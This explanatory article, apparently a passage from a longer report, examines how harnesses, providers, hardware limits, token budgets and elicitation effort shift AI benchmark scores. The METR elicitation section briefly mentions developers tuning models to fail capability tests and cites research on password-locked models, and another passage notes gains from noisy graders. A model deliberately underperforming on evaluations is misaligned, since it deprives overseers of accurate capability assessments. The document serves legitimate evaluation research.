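ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one approach for everybody, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair, The Decoder reported. According to the website Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objected to harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can switch on. Retained reasoning and compaction seem to be settings of that kind.

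### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize had decided to test it both ways. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

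| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

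The adapter scored higher and cost less at every level. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences among the adapter's scores mean little. The two harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 80 points, which is far too much to be luck.

The last row is odd because the adapter still added more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from how it handled the rest of the conversation. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason in private works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, but that's only a guess.

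Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter and Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Many people compared the two scores directly, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%. So about 55 of the 92 points between the two published scores came with the new model, and the other 37 came with the new harness and a different reasoning setting.

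### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize wants to know how close models are to general intelligence, and it thinks a truly general system wouldn't need anyone to prepare a harness for it. It also has evidence that a harness can supply the skill. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of them. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. Someone who saw only the first result would have credited the model with a strategy that people had worked out.

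That argument doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no strategy for any game. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its customers use them that way. A test that discards that reasoning measures a different system from the one people use.

ARC Prize also wants models to play under the same conditions as its human testers, who had no notepad and couldn't run code. But those testers could remember what they were thinking one move earlier. If a fair comparison means removing limits that only one side faces, as Firestone recommends, the adapter looks like the fairer harness, at least for memory.

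The standard harness does let a model remember things if it writes them down. Astra invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned, and it scored 62.7%, where Sol had scored 7.8%. Knowing what to write down could be seen as part of learning an unfamiliar game, or as an auxiliary demand, since a person can learn a game without taking notes. Scores can't settle this disagreement, which is the same kind as the one over counting in shuffled-alphabet puzzles.

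The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other models when each has to manage its memory through its own notes, but it's much too low as an estimate of how well Astra can learn such games. The 99.9% score shows what Astra achieves with the memory features OpenAI built for it, as it would for a customer who switches them on. To rank Astra against a rival on that basis, an evaluator would have to give the rival its own provider's features too.

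ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) does something similar on Terminal-Bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. It tests every model with a common baseline harness and, where one exists, with its provider's preferred harness.

Scores from more elaborate harnesses need a third label. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. For one maze game, Astra built a path-finder, a combat solver and a tool that predicted patrol movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the benchmark, but TNW reports that it finished all the levels using a harness Nvidia built.

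### Smaller differences in coding

On coding tests the harness usually matters less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows a highest score of roughly 72% and a lowest of roughly 55%. Epoch concludes, much as ARC Prize eventually did, that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding the limit of what current systems can do requires testing leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

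Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changed only the harness around each model. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The tasks included fixing bugs, building software and recovering data. The instructions, tests and 15-minute limit per run were the same for every harness. The last two columns show the tokens used in all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of solved tasks.

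| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The pass rates differed by at most 8 points, or four tasks. Even for that gap, the 95% interval runs from zero to 18 points in OpenCode's favour. Token use differed by a factor of about 40. OpenCode took only slightly more turns than Goose, so most of the difference in tokens comes from how much text the model processed per turn.

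The token gap does not show that OpenCode costs 40 times as much to run. Vats and Golev suspect that some of the gap comes from differences in how the harnesses report tokens. Providers also charge much less for text that the model has just processed, which is most of what an agent sends, because every request repeats the conversation so far. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) calculated costs from list prices for three harnesses, including OpenCode. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for one model.

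Harnesses can also change how an agent fails. In Vats and Golev's runs, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands-SDK sometimes finished with a solution that looked right but failed the tests, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A company choosing a repair agent might prefer one that stops over one that submits a bad patch, even if both have the same score.

### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

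An 8-point difference could come from the harness or from chance, because the same agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks in two runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that two runs through SWE-bench Verified can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed.

Liu and Han therefore used reruns as their baseline. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool, and then repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median case. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

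No harness was best for every model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which let them measure small differences, Liu and Han ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

There were real exceptions in both directions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, likely because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 of OpenCode's runs ended that way, and all but one failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits that explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076). These failures look spurious because the remedy is so simple.

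With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same harness scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, in two runs each. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. The best harness for one model on one set of tasks may not be the best for another model or set of tasks.

### Why the sizes disagree

Memory probably explains most of the difference between ARC-AGI-3 and the coding tests. In the games, the agent has to discover the rules by acting, and once the harness has dropped what it learned, the agent can't look it up. A coding agent that forgets what it read can open the file again. Its changes are saved on the computer, and it can rerun the tests to check its progress. If the harness dropped the first half of the repair agent's run, the agent would lose some time, but it wouldn't have to learn from scratch what the program does.

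The harness's effect also varied by task in *A²E* (2026), which compares nine harnesses with the same underlying model. Success rates differed considerably more between harnesses on τ-Bench, where the agent deals with a simulated user, than on DeepSearchQA.

The effect on the score also depends on how much the harnesses differ. The popular coding harnesses all let the model read files, change them and run commands, whereas the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in something that the task depends on. A badly connected harness can lower the score even more. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gap reflects how the harness was connected, not the model's ability or the quality of the harness.

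The harness's effect also depends on the model. Epoch AI found that harnesses have an especially large effect on weaker models, and the models in its SWE-bench comparison are older than most of those Liu and Han tested. That may be why Epoch's differences of 11 and 15 points are larger than most of Liu and Han's on the same benchmark. Even so, *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four recent models with four harnesses on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and found an 18-point gap between harnesses for one model, averaged over four attempts at each task. Which harness scored highest again depended on the model.

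Small samples make these differences harder to detect. If outcomes change as often as they did in Liu and Han's reruns, a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. So although Vats and Golev found no clear effect of the harness on the pass rate, with only 50 tasks they could have missed a real one.

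A gap described as "up to" some number is the largest of several, and the largest of several noisy gaps usually overstates the true difference. On public leaderboards, each team also chooses its own harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranges from 59.4% to 80.2% on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, depending on the harness. Some of those 21 points may reflect how much work each team put into tuning its entry.

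### The company that runs the model

Evaluators usually access a model over the internet, and it runs on computers that someone else operates. Several companies may offer the same open model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, and in principle their versions are identical.

Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions. It changed nothing else and averaged four runs. Every model's score depended on the provider. GLM-4.6 varied the most, scoring around 80% with some providers and under 40% with others, according to The Decoder.

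Most of the problems Epoch found were practical rather than scientific. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised, or refused requests because they were too busy. In one case, the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the provider, so three levels of effort gave the same result. The problems affected newer models more than established ones, which is awkward because people most want test results when a model has just come out.

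Epoch counted a question as failed if the provider still returned an error after three retries. For the scores it normally publishes, however, it clears up nearly all errors first. The differences are therefore larger than a careful evaluator would report, but an evaluator who didn't check the error messages could easily publish them.

### The computer the agent works on

A multiple-choice test needs only the computer that runs the model. A coding agent also needs a machine where it can install software and run tests, and that machine can run out of memory.

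Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that began after Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of its tasks failed because of errors on the machines. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had guaranteed each run that amount but had also made it a hard limit, so a brief spike in memory use could kill the run. The system behind the official leaderboard tolerates such spikes.

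Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from the strict limit to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Limit on resources | Runs lost to machine errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No difference beyond noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline (p < 0.01) |

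Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. This barely changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed weren't heading toward a correct solution. Raising resources further increased the success rate by almost 4 more points, while machine errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every crash avoided in this range had become a success, more than 2 points of that gain would be unexplained.

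Those points came from making the task easier. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model to data. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of standard software, which works on a machine with plenty of memory. On a machine with little memory, the installation uses it all up before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves in a small program, which works on either machine. A strict memory limit therefore favors the second approach, so two evaluators who use different limits are giving different tests.

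Either limit can be right, depending on the purpose of the test. A company that will run its repair agent on small machines should test it on small machines. Someone who wants to know whether the AI model can fit the statistical model at all should allow more memory, or at least tell the agent how much it has.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of computing resources, such as memory, and a higher limit at which the machine stops the run, so that crashes aren't mistaken for difficulty. The gap between the two should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two ends differ by no more than noise. A limit of three times the guaranteed amount met both conditions for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other benchmarks will need other values. When Anthropic varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, five times the memory raised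 the score by only 1.54 points, because those tasks need less memory.

Anthropic found that the effect ran in the same direction in several of its own models, but it hasn't rigorously tested anyone else's. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points on agentic coding benchmarks unless both agents ran on matching, documented set-ups. Even matching the machines may not be enough, because Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day. This is probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, though Anthropic hasn't measured the size of the effect.

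## How much do tokens, time and extra attempts change the score?

Two evaluators who use the same harness on identical machines can still report different scores if one stops the runs earlier. Agents solved about 8% of a set of private hacking tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An evaluator who used the lower limit would have recorded those tasks as failures.

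AISI researchers then looked for the same effect in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 12 models on seven benchmarks, though not every model was tested on every benchmark.

In the main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on five benchmarks. These were the coding tests TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro; FrontierMath, which has very hard mathematics problems; Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many academic subjects; and HealthBench, which scores medical advice against criteria that doctors wrote. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results from 71 short hacking tasks and from The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

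The set-up was more generous than usual in three ways:

- The limit was 5 to 30 million tokens per run in the main experiment, and up to 100 million in the hacking tests. It covered everything the model read and wrote.
- The harness used compaction whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.
- In the main experiment, the agent could submit an answer up to 999 times, and after each one a prompt invited it to refine the answer or try another approach.

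With feedback, the agent learned whether each submitted answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. Without feedback, it learned only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, the run also ended if a separate model judged that three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

### Reading a success curve

Suppose the repair agent tries to fix a difficult fault in five runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 0.5 million tokens in one run, 3 million in another and 8 million in a third, and fails in the other two. The score is then 20% with a limit of 1 million tokens per run, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million.

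The success curve shows all these scores at once. For each number of tokens t, it gives the share of runs that have succeeded by then:

y(t) = runs that have succeeded by t tokens / all runs

To find out whether the curve is still rising at the end, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase. In the example, the score rises by 20 points between 5 and 10 million tokens, so the slope is 20 / 0.301, or about 66 points per tenfold increase. The slope can't stay that high because only 40 points are left to gain.

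McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1 point. This is a strict standard, because with 100 tasks and five runs each, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to put a model above that threshold. A model whose curve counts as "still rising" may therefore have very little left to gain.

If the cap stopped the two runs that didn't succeed, an evaluator can conclude only that the agent needed more than 10 million tokens. It might have succeeded after 11 million, or never. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The same problem arises when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, because nobody knows how long they will live. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats an agent's time to success the same way, recording either the success or the cut-off, whichever comes first.

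This treatment is valid only if the reason for stopping a run comes from outside the run and reveals nothing more about how it would have ended, a condition set out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). A limit fixed in advance meets this condition, but an evaluator breaks it by stopping runs that look hopeless.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gives an extreme example of a token limit causing failure. An agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because it had usually used up its tokens before writing anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62, so the first result greatly understated what it could do.

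Most of the unsuccessful runs in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment ended before using up the token budget. On four of the five benchmarks, at least 92% of the runs without feedback stopped because the agent kept giving the same answer. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share, 34.5%, used up the budget. A run in which the agent repeats a wrong answer with millions of tokens left is better evidence of a limit on its ability than a run that the cap interrupts, although a different prompt might still help the agent make progress.

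### How much the larger budgets added

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the largest budget in common use and measured how much the score rose with a larger one. The gains are averages across models and both feedback conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain, points | Spread across models, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | ±11.0 |
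| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | ±10.4 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | ±1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | ±0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | ±0.4 |

The two large gains are uncertain. For both, the spread is almost as large as the average, so some models gained a lot and others very little. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in this study, so each was worth 8.3 points, and some of its public problems may have been in the newer models' training data. For Humanity's Last Exam, the published limit of 64,000 tokens covers only what a model writes, while the study's count also includes what it reads. This makes the starting point a little too low and the gain look larger.

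Coding agents can need many tokens, even though the gains on the coding tests were small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two coding benchmarks by about 25%, and the usual budgets are already large enough to capture most of that improvement. The benchmarks' developers publish limits on time or turns, not tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues worked out the token equivalents from their own runs. SWE-Bench Pro may also have had little room for improvement, because OpenAI considers roughly 30% of the full benchmark broken, and the models left about the same share of tasks unsolved on average even with ten attempts per task.

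On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps most when an agent can use it to, for example, run its code, test an attack or revise a failed approach. A model that writes medical advice without tools has fewer ways to find its own mistakes.

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on the short hacking tasks all ten were still improving at 50 million. AISI thinks The Last Ones, a longer attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Two models' scores on it leveled off as the budget grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the much newer Mythos Preview apparently leveled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

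Each further improvement usually takes a larger increase in budget than the last. In AISI's hacking tests, every doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept finding better solutions, but at the largest budgets each tenfold increase brought smaller gains than earlier increases had.

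Sometimes a larger budget adds almost nothing to the score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found a negligible gain for one model on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. But a small measured gain is informative only if the original runs were long enough. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) estimated the effect of lower limits by cutting finished runs short. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from a higher limit on Cybench, but its original runs also had a low limit, so they included hardly any high-budget work.

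### Limits on time

A time limit can hide an ability in the same way. TerminalBench gives agents between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes.

Unequal limits can also distort comparisons between agents and people. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, the METR researcher joelbkr gives the example of PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. People with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. The shorter limit for agents was reasonable in April 2025, because agents then stopped improving after a few hours, but joelbkr expects that agents a year later could have used the extra time.

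Agents don't always use the time they have. On PostTrainBench they get 10 hours to train a small language model, and longer runs tend to have better results, but several agents stopped after two to four hours on average. Raising the limit wouldn't help those agents, so the evaluator would have to get them to keep working.

### Comparing old and new models

A new model can score higher than an old one because it solves new tasks, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it finishes them before the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues separate the three:

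- Reach is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

Their regressions give these estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. The Last Ones is missing because it's a single task.

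| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | 75% fewer |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | 19% fewer |

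Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and on three of them the gains came mostly from the harder tasks. Reliability improved on five benchmarks and efficiency on four. Newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so this comparison could understate their progress in efficiency. But the overall pattern hardly changed when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

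Suppose an old and a new repair agent each get 1 million tokens per fault, and both repair the same 20 easy faults. The evaluator would report no progress, even though the new agent could repair 15 harder faults if it had 5 million tokens for each. A low budget can also exaggerate progress. If the new agent can repair only the same faults as the old one but needs fewer tokens per repair, it will finish more repairs before the cut-off, and its higher score will make it look able to repair faults that the old agent couldn't.

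Token budgets affect estimates of how quickly AI is advancing. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of hacking task the model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best current models, AISI's estimate rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens even in the successful run that uses the fewest, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. So far it has checked this only for hacking and software engineering.

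It's less clear whether newer models gain more from each additional token. AISI thinks they do. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, finds that newer models score higher at any given budget and can make use of larger budgets, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues found that, once models had begun to solve tasks, newer ones improved faster with extra tokens on three benchmarks, but there was little or no trend on the other three.

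Low budgets can also widen the gap between models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) varied how much two models could reason. GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 25.5 points at the low setting but by only 4.3 at the high setting, because Gemini improved by 23.6 points while GPT-5.4 barely changed. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models on three reasoning benchmarks and found that changing the budget can even reverse the models' order. They also found that 3% to 19% of the questions got worse answers with a larger budget. Their largest budget was only 4,096 tokens, so these results may not carry over to agents.

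### Does the study help the agents too much?

On Humanity's Last Exam, agents that were told whether each answer was correct raised their score by 25.2 points between their first submission and their best one. Without that feedback, the gain was 9.3 points. Agents with feedback needed about 13 submissions to get most of their gain, and some of it probably came from ruling out wrong answers until one was correct. Most people who ask an agent a difficult question don't know the answer, so they can't give it this feedback.

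To limit guessing, McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, and the rule against repeated answers stopped agents from submitting the same one indefinitely. They also had two stronger models regrade a sample of the answers, which showed that the original grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong ones. The gains on this benchmark therefore didn't come from agents submitting wrong answers until the grader accepted one. These precautions don't stop an agent from guessing when there are only a few plausible answers.

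Their main reply is that repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks even without feedback. Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success on only two of them, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The difference on SWE-Bench Pro was small, with gains of 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. They consider feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check an answer, such as when an agent runs its code. That's reasonable, but a repair agent's own tests are usually weaker than a hidden grader. The results with feedback show what an agent could do with a perfect checker, which few users have.

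Even the condition without feedback gives some help, because a run gets credit if *any* of its submissions is correct. If the repair agent submits four patches and only the second one works, the company still has to work out which patch to install. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also scored these runs by the first or last submission alone. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct repair once they had one. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

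HealthBench's grader is also noisy. Compared with the stronger graders, it scored 17.0% of the submissions much too high and 18.1% much too low. When the study keeps the best of several scores, it favours submissions that the grader overrated, so some of the gain from extra attempts on HealthBench may be grading error. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out over many submissions, but this applies only when the scores are averaged.

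### When a flat curve reflects the test

A curve can also flatten because of how the evaluator lets the agent spend its tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget above the usual level added 0.3 points, but letting agents submit more than once added 14.4. Published SWE-Bench Pro tests that state a submission limit allow only one, which lowers scores more than the usual token limit does.

Evaluators can also split the tokens across several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, although part of any such gain is the luck of having ten tries. On FrontierMath and the two coding tests, the gain was only 3 to 6 points. An agent that must explore a program before repairing it achieves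 little with a tenth of the budget. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and a few did better with one long run.

METR had a similar experience with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks. joelbkr reports that a single attempt usually stops improving after a while, but the best of many attempts keeps getting better. Because these tasks let the agent see its own score, a simple harness could run several short attempts in sequence and keep the best one. The same model's score would then keep rising instead of levelling off.

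McFadyen and colleagues accept that their flat curves may be due more to their set-up than to the models. They used one harness and simple methods, and they present their results as a lower bound. A single flat curve shows that more tokens didn't help when used in one particular way, which isn't enough to establish a model's limit.

### Reporting the curve

METR (2026) suggests that one score is enough if the curve of score against budget flattens at a fairly low budget. If the curve keeps rising, the score has to come with information about the budget. Evaluators often report the score at the point where the curve levels off, but some curves never do. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish the whole curve, along with the rules on submissions and feedback, and to compare models over the same wide range of budgets. They checked 61 published sources on these benchmarks and found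 that 42 gave no token limit, so readers of those sources can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a tight budget.

An evaluator can produce the curve from one set of long runs by recording when each success came. This takes fewer runs than repeating the test at every budget, but it may understate what an agent could do with a small budget. METR points out that someone who expects to work for a week starts differently from someone who has a day. An agent that expects 10 million tokens may spend the first million reading the program, while one that knows it has only 1 million may go straight to a likely fix. In the power-electronics experiments, an agent that received a notice about its budget used the notice to stop in time.

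Cost is the main practical objection. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 a run, making five runs at each of 71 tasks costs about $3,500 per model. *EarlyEval* (2026) reduces the cost by stopping a run once a program trained on other agents' runs can predict the result. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early, used roughly 30% fewer tokens and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. That's accurate enough for many comparisons during development. Stopping early is riskier when the aim is to find a new model's limit, because the program may stop a run that would have recovered late in a way earlier agents never managed.

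The right budget also depends on who will use the score. AISI describes a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish anything, falls as a larger budget lets more runs succeed, and rises again when the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. A company might set its repair agent's budget near the point where cost per success is lowest. If it will pay for only 1 million tokens per fault, the relevant score in the invented example is 20%. A regulator worried about what a well-funded attacker could do needs to know that the score was 60% at 10 million tokens and still rising.

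## How do evaluators know that they have tried hard enough to bring out an ability?

When an agent fails, the evaluator can raise the budget, rewrite the prompt, add a tool, or train the model on similar tasks. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it has no natural end. The repair agent may fail with fifty prompts and still succeed with the fifty-first, so only a genuine success settles whether it can do the task.

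In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't reasonable when the task is to translate words. To show that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

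Evaluators need a rule for when to stop looking for an ability, and some reason to think that their methods would have found it if the agent had it.

### METR's procedure

In 2024, METR published guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities in tests. They are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without having to make all those improvements first. Measuring the model only as it stands would be a mistake, because someone who steals it can train it further, and users of a popular model will try many prompts. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test.

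The procedure has seven steps:

1. The evaluators train the model at least to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They give it the best harness they have, with a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the agent, they use the strongest.
2. They run the agent on a set of development tasks, look for the most important causes of failure, and try to remove them by changing the prompt, the harness or the training.
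3. They repeat this until they have fixed every spurious failure (the kind with a simple, general remedy). They must also have dealt with every other major type of failure, or have dealt with the five biggest and found that new types keep appearing.
4. They run the agent on a separate set of test tasks. They correct the spurious failures that turn up there, and count most of the others against the agent.
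5. They check the results for warning signs.
6. They put a reference model, such as GPT-4, through the same procedure and check that its score is about what they would expect.
7. They write a report on the results and vouch for them.

The third step, the stopping rule, lets evaluators stop while the agent still fails often, as long as they have made a real effort and each fix uncovers a different problem. The number five is a judgement with no experiment behind it, but it prevents an evaluator from giving up after one unsuccessful prompt and gives an outsider something to check. METR suggests that a third party read the records of the failed runs and confirm that each one has an explanation the rules allow.

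Several warning signs concern the pattern of scores. If the tasks range from very easy to very hard, the success rate should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest to nearly zero on the hardest. Successes on the hardest tasks may mean a lucky guess is enough to pass. If the agent does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluators may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks, and they should try a version with less fitting. If the total score drops significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR also treats that as evidence of manipulation.

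In the report, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically and that they don't expect another team to beat their score by much. They don't have to rule out every improvement. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. Ideally, a second team later tries to do better, which is a much stronger check because the declaration covers only what the first team knows.

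### The UK institute's protocol

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) introduces a checklist that AISI wrote for its own researchers. They should compare each new technique with a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they are doing, and run a small pilot study. They should also fix glaring failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might raise the score. They also report techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

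METR's rule sets when evaluators may stop working on one agent. AISI's protocol is designed more to make experiments comparable, so that an institute testing many models learns which techniques usually work. Both depend on someone noticing why runs fail, which takes a lot of reading. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 records of test runs, which found refusals and faults in how agents used their tools.

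AISI also relates elicitation to the people who might misuse a model. These people differ in how well they can write prompts and build harnesses, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they can afford. Deciding which of them to worry about makes "hard enough" easier to define. An evaluator worried about amateurs can stop once the agent has had the help an amateur could give it, while one worried about a well-funded group has to go much further.

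### Why the final test needs fresh tasks

Suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 faults, and all 20 are equally good. With any of them, the repair agent has a 60% chance of repairing each fault. The scores will still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07

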